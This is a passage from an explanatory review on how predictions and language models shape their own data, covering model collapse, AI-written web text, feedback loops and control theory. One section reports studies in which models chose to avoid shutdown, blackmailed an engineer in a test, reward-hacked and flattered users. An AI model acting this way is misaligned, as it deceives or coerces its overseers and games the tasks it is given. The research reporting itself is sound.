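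To estimate the system's effect, the researchers used the fixed cut-offs that sort students into risk categories. Students just on either side of a cut-off are very similar, but those on the riskier side get a more serious label. If that label leads to useful help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

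Small effects are hard to detect this way. With 1,000 students on each side of a cut-off and a graduation rate of about 80%, chance could easily produce a difference of three percentage points. The method also measures only the label's effect on students near a cut-off. It would miss any benefit from teachers paying more attention to every student because the system exists.

Even so, the result shows that a prediction can be accurate without being very useful. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argue that the state could target help just as efficiently using only information about students' schools and districts. If so, even very accurate individual scores would add little, because the state could find most of the students who need help by finding the struggling schools.

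### When is accuracy good news?

If an institution uses predictions to prevent what they predict, continued accuracy is usually a bad sign. When flagged patients return to hospital as often as the model predicted they would without extra care, the care either isn't working or isn't reaching them. If they return less often, that is encouraging, provided the patients and their other treatment haven't changed.

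When doctors use predicted survival to decide who gets a treatment, the accuracy of the predictions does not show whether those decisions help or harm patients. The cancer centre's AUC would also have risen if radiotherapy had been harming the patients with slow tumours and the centre had stopped giving it to them instead. To tell these cases apart, the centre has to check how many patients survive.

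Accuracy is better evidence of success when the goal is to find something and the records don't depend on the search. Most people whose cars are stolen report it to the police, whether or not a patrol was nearby. If the software's target areas have more car thefts than the analysts' areas, even though patrols deter some thieves, the software is probably choosing the right streets. A department can't test drug predictions this way, because a drug sale on an unpatrolled street usually leaves no record that could prove the model wrong.

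## Do language models change the text and the people they learn from?

People now publish a great deal of text written by language models, so newer models learn partly from older models' output. They may also learn from people whose writing has changed because they read that output, and from what people write about AI. Researchers have no version of the last few years of the web without chatbots to use for comparison, so most of the evidence comes from small experiments.

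### A hundred recipes

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can follow when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. The usual starting point is work by Shumailov and colleagues, first circulated in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) uses their set-up, in which each model learns only from its predecessor's output. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models produce rare events and unusual phrasing less often than common ones, so each generation loses a little more of them.

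Imagine a dataset of 100 different recipes and a very simple model that repeats recipes at random, in proportion to how often they appear in its data. The model produces 100 recipes, and these become the whole dataset for the next model. By chance, some recipes appear two or three times in the new dataset, and about 37 don't appear at all, so no later model can produce them.

| Generation | Different recipes left, on average |
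|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

After around 200 generations, typically only one recipe remains. Random sampling alone causes this loss, even without errors in any of the models. The same thing happens when each model learns a bell curve from its predecessor's samples. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that the curve narrows to a single point.

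Most early studies of model collapse threw away the old data at every step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues let real and generated data accumulate instead, and found that language models trained this way did not collapse.

If the developer keeps the original recipes, none can vanish, though some become more common than others. Each recipe starts with 1% of the dataset. One round of replacement typically moves that share by about 1 percentage point, and ten rounds move it by about 3. If the developer instead adds each new batch to the old data, the first generated batch makes up 1/2 of the total, the next 1/3, the next 1/4 and so on. The variance that each batch adds is proportional to the square of its share, and 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.645. However many rounds there are, the typical shift never exceeds about 0.8 points, less than a single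 round of replacement causes.

A developer might also collect a fresh dataset for each new model, in which a share λ is generated text and the rest is new human text. Each model then has λ times the previous model's error, plus some new sampling error. In the long run, the variance of the error is 1/(1 − λ²) times what it would be with human text alone, which is 1.01 times at 10% generated text, 1.33 times at 50% and 5.3 times at 90%. As in the retraining theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, old errors die away if each round multiplies them by less than 1. Bertrand and colleagues proved a similar result for more realistic models. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, they showed that training stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of clean data stays high.

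*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theorem by Dohmatob and colleagues in which a model can stop improving as its dataset grows, even if as little as 0.1% of the data is generated. This is compatible with the stability results, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. If generated recipes call for 10% too much salt and make up 0.1% of the data, collecting more of the same mixture never removes the error, but the average recipe calls for only 0.01% too much salt. How much this limit matters depends on how wrong the generated text is.

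*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. That is true as long as training continues on model output, but a developer who has kept the original recipes can train a new model on them.

### How much of the web did AI write?

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers often use for training. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. More than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed such signs.

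The detection program flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released, so roughly one percentage point of the 9.4% it flagged on .com sites in early 2026 is probably false alarms. The one-third figure may not hold for the web as a whole. According to Pew Research Center, which published the study, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample.

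Studies of new material give similar or higher figures. Dolezal and colleagues, whom Pew cites, put the figure at 35% of newly published websites. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Graphite, which classified about half of new articles as mainly AI-generated. That share rose quickly until late 2024 but has stayed level since early 2025.

Model collapse depends more on generated text's share of the training data than on its share of new pages. By the formula above, if a developer trained on the whole archive, with 10% generated text, the added error would be barely noticeable. Training only on new articles would raise the error's variance by a third. These are rough guides, since real models don't copy recipes, and people edit what models write or publish only the better results. Models also learn from one another's output, which *What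 happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) treats as more realistic than a model learning only from its own. One model's text may then fill gaps in another's data or pass on its errors.

Developers already train language models on text that other models wrote, because the web archives they use contain generated pages. The evidence that this causes collapse, however, comes from experiments and proofs. Released models have kept improving as AI text spread across the web. This fits the finding that human text in the training data prevents collapse, but it doesn't show that the generated text did no harm, because developers were also filtering their data and using more computing power.

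### Do people pick up a model's habits?

All these results treat human text as free of models' influence. If people start to write like the models they read, a developer who removed every generated page would still be training on text that models had influenced.

The language of the web has changed since ChatGPT's release. Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 words and phrases typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", in pages published since then. These terms appeared about 12 times per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 26 times in early 2026. The frequency of em dashes roughly doubled. The counts can't show whether people have changed how they write, because they include pages that AI wrote. If AI wrote a third of the pages and human writing hadn't changed, the AI pages would need about 54 of these terms per 10,000 words to produce the rise. That is four and a half times the human rate,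 which is plausible.

Language models have also changed the text of research papers. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak and colleagues estimated from a sudden jump in the use of certain words that language models had helped to write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. The estimate measures how many researchers use these models, but we can learn little from it about how they write without them.

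Speech is a better test than writing, since people can't paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in academic talks and podcasts after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot helped write, though this is more likely in lectures than in conversational podcasts. Words can also spread from person to person, so the rise doesn't show that each speaker learned them from a model.

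Changes in judgement matter more than changes in vocabulary. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people to an AI system and back to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as more sad.

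The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were unreliable. If the labels are pure noise and 53% of them are "sad", the faces don't help predict a label, so the best strategy is to answer "sad" every time. A model trained on labels like these did that. Another model, trained on accurate labels with the same small bias added, reproduced the 3-point bias without enlarging it.

New participants then judged faces, saw the biased model's answer each time and had a chance to change their own. When the model's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer in about a third of cases. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer for each face, also shifted. They had said "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the model's answers, and 61.4% of the time by the last block of trials. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.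 When the researchers told participants that the AI's answers came from a person, the bias still grew, but by less.

The experiment covered only one round of the feedback loop. Nobody trained a second model on the answers of people the first had influenced, so the claim that the bias would keep growing with each round is an extrapolation. The faces were also hard to judge, and the participants had no stake in the result. People may resist a model's influence more on subjects they know. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI system improved people's judgements, so people's readiness to learn from a model can help or harm them.

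Conversations with chatbots can also affect how people treat each other. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering replies made users less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or repair the relationship. Users also trusted and preferred the models that flattered them. If users' ratings then become a training reward, the chatbot learns to flatter more, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

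There is less evidence that models narrow the range of people's ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly, but those stories were more alike. This shows that variety falls while people are using the model. Whether their ideas or opinions remain more alike without it is still conjecture.

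### Stories about AI in the training data

People also write about AI, and they often describe it as dangerous. Models learn from science fiction about rogue computers and from research on deceptive AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that they also learn from users' accounts of their conversations with chatbots. If a model learns from this text how AI systems typically behave, and then behaves that way, the descriptions are self-fulfilling.

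At least once, researchers have accidentally changed a later language model by publishing their observations of an earlier one. In a 2024 experiment, they told a version of Claude that its developer wanted it to play down animal suffering, and then published the transcripts. About 150,000 of these ended up in the data for Claude Opus 4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Anthropic reports in the model's 2025 system card that an early version sometimes wrote as if it had instructions to protect Jones Foods, the fictional chicken company in the experiment. Further training mostly removed this. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts affected the model's behaviour more broadly, but because the model had been trained on them, it could no longer rely on tests based on that experiment. Anthropic now adds a marker to the transcripts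 it publishes so that developers can keep them out of training data.

Researchers measure such effects by adding artificial documents to a model's training data. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote documents that discussed reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating on the task) without demonstrating it. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents that described Claude as prone to it, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents that described Claude as never doing it. Realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, removed the most harmful effects and greatly weakened the rest.

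In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models from scratch, changing only the training text about AI. They asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of situations. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against the developers' intentions, for example by avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents about AI in the training text described the same kinds of situation as some of the questions, but not the rest.

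| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added, about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added, about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the larger effect. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text only slightly preferred the aligned action, and the documents about misbehaving AI would have to change it only a little to make it look indifferent. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model with good examples still chose misaligned actions only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. But the model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one too, which isn't what you'd expect from a simple self-fulfilling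 prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has seen it described.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a larger model, similar to o4-mini, which then underwent reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the documents again had the expected effect, but it was smaller and tended to fade during the later training. In more realistic conversations, the model behaved at least as well with either set of documents as with neither. When the model acted as an agent, taking a series of actions on its own, the averages did not differ significantly.

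Anthropic had more success. In one of its tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and could blackmail the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

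The later training may explain why these two results differ. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents influence what a model learns from later examples. Two models trained on different descriptions of their intended values adopted different values from identical later training.

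A small number of contrary training examples can override that influence. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who hire crews according to a charter, even when another crew is cheaper. They then taught it the job with 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When the charter later required a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter reduced that figure to 13%. In conversation, the model trained with these replacements still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

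A model can also repeat what its training documents said, yet respond to later training in the opposite way from what the documents' writers intended. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, wrote roughly 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped that a model trained on these documents could then learn to cheat on programming tests without starting to misbehave elsewhere. The model did describe reward hacking more favourably. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Giving the same reassurance as an instruction while the model was learning to cheat did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

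Most of these experiments used large numbers of AI-written documents on a single theme, which may not affect models the way scattered writing on the real web does. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared extra training on human-written documents with extra training on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content. Only the questions and answers made models broadly misaligned, in up to about 10% of replies. The most relevant figure for the real web is the fall from 45% to 31% that Tice and colleagues found when they removed existing text about AI. That fall is hard to interpret, because the filter removed about 9% of all documents, and a model trained on little text about AI may not recognise what is at stake in a question about shutdown.

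Developers can change how a model behaves by adding documents about AI to its training data, and Anthropic says it has used this method on its released models since Claude Opus 4.5. No one has proven that the web's ordinary stories about dangerous AI make today's chatbots more dangerous. Writing about people may also affect how models behave. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that descriptions of AI users affect how much models trust those users and cooperate with them.

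### An agent that reads its own results

An agent can also influence its own data within a single session, without retraining. For example, an agent managing a shop's stock might halve the price of jam, which normally sells 20 jars a week. It sees 60 jars sell and records weekly demand as 60. It then restores the price and orders 240 jars for the next four weeks. Only 80 sell, because the sales it had accurately recorded depended on its own discount.

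Feedback within a session can also lead a model to cheat. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024) let four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, attempt tasks repeatedly and reflect on each attempt. Nobody trained the models between attempts, yet they began to exploit flaws in how the tasks were scored. The researchers had chosen tasks that allowed cheating, so the result shows that reflection can be enough to produce it, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

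A false record of a model's past behaviour can still influence the model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving it a long, invented history in which the assistant had already gone along with harmful requests. The model then gave harmful advice about 25% of the time, much as earlier models had. An agent that took a bad shortcut early in a long task has a similar record in its context, but we can't tell from this test how strongly a real record would affect it.

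Closing the session normally clears this record, which limits how long the loop can continue. But many agents keep notes for later sessions. If the stock agent writes "jam: 60 a week" in its notes and leaves out the price cut, the next session will start with the same mistake.

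## Can a system measure its influence without exercising it?

Halving the price of jam tripled weekly sales, and the stock agent would have learned this if it had noted both prices. But it could not have learned this from its records if the price had never changed. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, has dealt with this problem since about 1960 and has an exact answer in some special cases.

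### When acting doesn't affect what a controller knows

Suppose a controller heats a room, and one unit of heat is known to raise the temperature by 2 degrees. The thermometer is imprecise, so the controller estimates 18 degrees when the room is at 17. If it adds one unit of heat, the room goes to 19 and the estimate to 20. If it adds nothing, the room stays at 17 and the estimate at 18. The estimate is 1 degree too high either way, because the controller accounts exactly for the effect of its own heating.

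The separation principle extends this to a class of systems. The next state must be a weighted sum of the current state and the action, with known weights, plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The controller must minimize a quadratic penalty, which grows with the square of the distance from the target and of the effort used. An engineer can then design the best estimator without considering how the controller will use it, and the best controller as if the exact state were known. Connecting the two gives the best possible system. Engineers use the term "certainty equivalence" for acting as if the estimate were exact.

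The separation principle is harder to prove than it looks. Georgiou and Lindquist explain in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) that this is because each action depends on earlier measurements and changes later ones. Some early proofs overlooked that a nonlinear control rule can stop the system's states from following a bell curve.

In such a system, how much the controller changes the room does not affect the accuracy of its estimates. But this is true only because someone has already measured what the heater does.

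### When the effect is unknown

Now suppose nobody knows the heater's effect, b:

next state = state + b × action + noise.

If the action is zero, b drops out of the equation. The state then changes only because of the noise, so the controller learns nothing about b however long it observes.

A larger action teaches more. Let σ² be the variance of the controller's belief about b, which measures how uncertain it is, and let Q be the variance of the noise. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give the variance that remains after an action u:

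σ²Q / (σ²u² + Q).

The table sets σ² and Q to 1.

| Size of action | Remaining variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 |

Small actions can replace a large one, but it takes disproportionately many of them. By this formula, each action adds u²/Q to the inverse of the variance, so an action a tenth as large provides a hundredth of the information. An engineer who wants to disturb the room a tenth as much each time needs 100 times as many trials to get an equally precise estimate.

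In 1960 and 1961, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term "dual control" for problems in which an action both moves the system and provides information about it. These two purposes can conflict. Suppose the state is 1 unit above its target, and each unit of action changes it by an unknown amount b, estimated at 0.1 with a variance of 0.99. Large actions carry no penalty. A certainty-equivalent controller treats the estimate as exact and chooses an action of −10. If b is really 1, this sends the state to −9. A cautious controller minimises the expected squared distance from the target, allowing for the uncertainty about b, and chooses −0.1, which barely moves the state.

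With a noise variance of 1, the reckless action removes 99% of the variance in the belief about b, and the cautious one removes 1%. The cautious controller may stay cautious indefinitely because it never learns enough to act. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

The cautious choice is best when only one action remains, since no later decision could benefit from better information. With two actions left, it can be better to probe, which means acting partly in order to learn. In Klenske and Hennig's two-step example, the expected loss is lowest when the first action is some distance above or below zero. Even in this short example, no exact formula gives the best action, so they estimate it by simulating many possible values of b and the noise. For longer problems, engineers rely on approximations.

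In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse formally defined the difference between the two kinds of system. As *Foundations of Value of Information* (2024) puts it, a control has no dual effect if earlier actions don't affect the expected future uncertainty. A heater meets this condition only if its effect is known. The definition also covers actions that only change how well the controller can see, because it doesn't matter why the uncertainty depends on the action, as *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out. A police patrol that deters nobody would still have a dual effect, because the department learns more about the streets where it sends officers.

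Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, report that Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in the "only if" part and gave a counterexample. Wang and co-authors add that an action can change a controller's information without affecting its choice of action. If future costs depend on b but not on how accurately the controller estimates it, probing has no value. Before measuring a model's influence, a developer should likewise ask which later decision the result could change.

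### Estimating a prediction's effect from records

A bank that has used a credit model for years has records of thousands of predictions and their outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when such records are enough to learn how predictions affect outcomes. The method is to train a second model to predict each person's outcome y from both the known facts x and the original prediction ŷ. If this works, the bank can enter a new credit model's predictions into the second model to predict the outcomes before anyone uses the new credit model. The method assumes that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it is about, and doesn't change the facts used to make it.

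Existing records often aren't enough to measure a system's influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's predicted default risk rises by 4 percentage points for each payment an applicant has missed, starting from zero, and that a higher prediction leads to a higher interest rate. The true default rate, in per cent, is 2x + 0.5ŷ, where x is the number of missed payments and ŷ is the prediction. Since ŷ is always 4x, the records show a default rate of 4x. They would show the same rate if predictions had no effect on defaults, or if only predictions affected them. The table shows what each of the three explanations implies for applicants with five missed payments if the bank adopts a new model that halves every prediction.

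| Explanation | Default rate | Under the old model, which predicts 20% | Under the new model, which predicts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions have no effect | 4x | 20% | 20% |
| Predictions have some effect | 2x + 0.5ŷ | 20% | 15% |
| Only predictions matter | ŷ | 20% | 10% |

More records from the old model can't help, because the bank never sees two applicants with the same facts and different predictions. Mendler-Dünner and co-authors prove more generally that records can't reveal a prediction's effect if the prediction follows from the facts by a fixed rule and nothing more is known about how the outcome arises.

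Researchers demonstrated the problem with US census records, to which they added simulated effects. When the original predictor was a fixed linear rule, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. When the predictor changed, the second model did worse than a model that ignored predictions. Using recorded predictions can therefore make a model less accurate if the developer doesn't check whether the effect of those predictions can be estimated.

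The simplest remedy is to add randomness. Suppose the bank randomly gives applicants with five missed payments a prediction of either 18% or 22%. Of those given 18%, 19% default, and of those given 22%, 21% default. The predictions differ by four percentage points and the default rates by two, so the bank recovers the 0.5. Control engineers use the same method. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) describes ways to add random noise to a controller's normal actions to learn about the system.

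In the census simulations, with 200,000 records, even a little noise was enough. But small amounts of noise require many records, as small actions do in the room. The bank needs about 12,800 applicants in each group to measure its two-point difference in default rates with a standard error of half a point. If it uses predictions of 19.8% and 20.2% instead, the difference shrinks to 0.2 points, and the same relative precision requires about 1.3 million applicants in each group. The results also apply only to predictions in the range the bank tried.

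If lenders randomized their predictions, they would also randomize interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and co-authors say regulation currently rules out. But some systems already contain randomness, for example because a developer adds noise to protect people's privacy, or because the staff who act on predictions sometimes decide similar cases differently.

Discrete outputs can replace randomness. If the bank rounds each prediction to the nearest 10%, it can compare applicants just below 15% with those just above it, as the Wisconsin study did with students near a cut-off. The result applies to other applicants if the effects of the facts and of the prediction add together.

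A predictor that is more complex than the process it predicts can also reveal its effect. Suppose the bank's predictor is 3x + 0.2x², while missed payments themselves raise the default rate linearly. With the same true effects, the default rate is 3.5x + 0.1x². The x² term must come from the predictions, and its coefficient is half the one in the predictor, so the predictions' effect is again 0.5.

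This remedy requires nothing extra, but it depends on knowing that the underlying relation is linear. If missed payments become more damaging as they add up, the bank will mistake that curve for the effect of its own predictions. Mendler-Dünner and co-authors expect large models to differ enough in shape from the processes they predict to avoid this mistake. But developers fit a predictor to past outcomes, so it tends to curve where the real process does. Randomised predictions are better evidence because they don't depend on this assumption.

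Every remedy requires saving the model's predictions. Mendler-Dünner and co-authors note that public datasets rarely include them. They also recommend changing a model gradually, because estimates become less reliable as a new model's predictions move further from the recorded ones.

### Silent deployment, holdouts and trials

In silent deployment, a developer runs a model on live cases without showing its outputs to anyone. This measures how accurate the model's private predictions are, and it is a sensible first test because it can reveal errors before they harm anyone. But it provides no information about the model's influence, because people can't respond to predictions they haven't seen.

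The hospital can learn more from silent predictions by showing some of them to doctors. It can score every patient but show doctors the scores of only a random subset. The other patients form a holdout, a group kept away from a system's outputs to measure the system's effect. If 40 in 100 patients with a score of 40% return to hospital when the score is hidden, and 20 in 100 return when doctors see it, the hospital knows that the model is accurate and that acting on its scores reduces readmissions.

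If the model helps people, those in the holdout go without that help. The table is for a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients, where about 30% of each group return. The margin of error is for the estimated difference between the groups, at 95% confidence.

| Share in the holdout | Patients whose scores stay hidden | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
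| 50% | 5,000 | ±1.8 points |

With the smallest holdout, a hospital could fail to detect a large benefit from the scores, but the largest would withhold them from half its patients. A holdout of 10% is often a reasonable compromise, and the hospital can end it once the scores' effect is clear.

Companies more often run randomised tests that compare two versions of a model. These measure only the difference between the versions. If both make viewers equally dependent on a video service, the test shows no difference in dependence, and detecting the effect would require a group that uses neither version.

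All these comparisons can mislead when a prediction given to one person affects someone else. Suppose a main road takes 30 minutes, and a country road takes 20 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 drivers who use it. A navigation app tests the country road on 20 drivers, who each save nearly 10 minutes. The app then sends all 2,000 of its drivers that way, and the trip takes 40 minutes. The test correctly measured the effect of rerouting a few drivers, but the decision about a full launch depended on the effect of rerouting all of them.

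Ordinary records may sometimes measure a system's influence better than a trial does. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a social network where similar people are connected. Friends then tend to receive similar predictions, so the recorded link between a person's prediction and outcome includes some of their friends' influence. A trial that changes one person's prediction at a time leaves that influence out. Separating the prediction's effect from that of the facts behind it still requires some other source of variation in the records.

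A holdout also does not measure effects that reach both groups, such as creators making longer videos when an algorithm favours length. Developers can avoid part of this problem by changing the system for a whole city, as Google Research did when it altered driving routes in ten US cities. But ten cities provide only ten comparisons, however many people live in them, and creators with a worldwide audience will hardly respond to a change in one city.

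Even a well-designed holdout needs time to measure slow effects, and a bank may want to replace its model before the three-year loans in the holdout have ended. If the holdout begins after launch, it includes people the system has already changed, like the X users who kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them.

### Ruling out models without deploying them

A developer usually wants to know about many possible models but can't run a trial of each. Researchers call the general form of this a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and learns what each one pays only by playing it. Playing a bad machine loses money, so the gambler has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one found so far.

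Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that a developer learns more from a deployment than a gambler learns from a play, which reveals only one payout. The developer sees all the data that the deployed model produced and can test any other model on them. The result can differ from the other model's performative risk, which is its expected loss on the data it would produce if deployed, because deploying that model would change the data. If the influence has a known limit, that difference is limited too.

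Suppose model A is in use and the developer wants to estimate the performative risk of model B, whose settings are a distance d from A's. Deploying B can change its average loss by at most Lεd, where ε is again the sensitivity and L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. B's performative risk is therefore within Lεd of its average loss on A's data.

For example, suppose Lε is 0.1 and model A has a performative risk of 0.20. Model B is at a distance of 0.5 from A and has a loss of 0.30 on A's data, so deploying it would give a risk between 0.25 and 0.35. The developer can discard B without exposing anyone to it. Model C is at the same distance and has a loss of 0.18 on the same data. Its risk lies between 0.13 and 0.23, so it might be better than A, but the developer has to deploy it to find out.

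The method of Jagadeesan and colleagues repeats this process, deploying models spread across the range still in contention and discarding whatever the results rule out. It sometimes deploys a model already known to be poor because the data narrow the limits on how well promising models nearby could perform. This is a form of probing that leaves the people who receive the poor predictions worse off.

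The cost is measured as regret, the total extra loss compared with having used the best model from the start. If the model has no influence, halving the guaranteed limit on average regret takes four times as many deployments. If it has influence, halving that limit may take eight times as many in an easy problem and 64 times as many in a harder one, where near-optimal models are spread over four dimensions.

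The search is much faster if the data shift in proportion to the settings. In the simplest version,

data = original data + μ × settings,

where μ is unknown. This has the same form as the equation for the heater, with μ in place of b. Once a developer has estimated μ from several different deployments, the same estimate applies to every other model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who knows the whole distribution map well enough to simulate it can retrain in the simulation, without interacting with the real world at all. But that knowledge has to come from somewhere, usually from earlier deployments.

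The limits on untried models have the same weakness, because the developer has to supply a value for ε. Observed shifts give only a minimum for ε. If two models a distance of 0.5 apart produce data that are 0.1 apart, ε is at least 0.2, but another pair might produce a larger shift. Jagadeesan and co-authors suggest that a traffic app's sensitivity is roughly proportional to the number of people who use it. A value taken from a small trial could then be far too low after launch, and the developer might discard the best model or keep a bad one.

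### Changing people and learning about them

Developers usually train a model on a sample and then release it to a larger population, and both groups may react to the model. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model can perform on the population when this happens. In one of their examples, a company tests a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco, retrains it as they change their routes, and then releases it across the Bay Area.

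They prove upper limits on the model's excess risk, which is how much worse it does than the best available model. Suppose at most m of the n people in the sample react in each round. If only the sample reacts, the limit has some terms that shrink as the sample grows, and one that is proportional to

(m/n)^(1/p) × (1 + r + r² + …),

with one term in the sum for each round of reaction. Here p is at least 1 and depends on how the theory measures the distance between datasets, while r combines the sensitivity with how far retraining moves the model when the data change. After four rounds, the sum is 1.9 if r is 0.5 and 15 if r is 2. A larger sample doesn't reduce this term if the same share of people react, so a company can't overcome the problem just by recruiting more test drivers.

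When the population reacts too, the worst case is that it reacts in the opposite way to the sample. For example, drivers in San Francisco, where the app is tested, might follow it in ways that confirm its forecasts, while drivers elsewhere avoid the roads it recommends. The model would perform very well in the test and fail after release. The theory gives no reason to expect this, but the test data alone can't rule it out.

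Rodemann and colleagues conclude from these limits that the first model, trained before anyone reacted, has the strongest guarantee. Later samples are still useful for estimating what share of the population will react, and a developer can combine several rounds to make the estimate more precise. The sample must represent the population, so the estimate would be unreliable if the test were confined to one city with unusual traffic.

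Rodemann and co-authors illustrate the limits with records from the German Federal Employment Agency, covering 2% of the labour market from 1975 to 2017. Employment offices try to predict who will stay unemployed for a long time, and may offer them training. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one change in their recorded details two weeks later. They treat these changes as reactions to a prediction and calculate, with 95% confidence, that the retrained model's error on the population would be at most 0.3 higher than its error on the sample.

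About 0.29 of the 0.3 allowance comes from the reactions and 0.01 from the limited size of the sample. Error is measured in log loss, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.69, so an allowance of 0.3 is large. The records contain no predictions, and people's details change for many reasons, so the figure illustrates the formula but doesn't measure any real system's influence.

In a second illustration, Rodemann and co-authors simulated sending between 1% and 50% of another 41,585 people to training, starting with those at highest predicted risk. They assumed that everyone trained found a job. The more people the agency trained, the higher the limit on the model's error became. They see this as a fundamental trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

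That is too strong as a general claim, because they prove that the guarantee gets weaker, which doesn't imply that the error gets larger. In their simulation, training always leads to a job, so if the agency sent everyone to training, a model that predicted a job for every person would never be wrong.

The trade-off doesn't contradict dual control, where a system learns more from a larger action, because the two results concern different unknowns. An agency that sends a random half of its high-risk clients to training can learn how well the training works by comparing them with the other half. If it sends all of them, its new records show only how they do with training, not how many would have found work without it.

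## Can a predictor be built with no stake in its effects?

Measuring a predictor's influence doesn't remove it, so several researchers have tried to build a predictor that isn't rewarded, in training or scoring, for the effects of its forecasts. Some change how they score forecasts, some score only the forecasts that nobody reads, and others keep all information about a forecast's effects out of training.

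### Why honest forecasts stop scoring best

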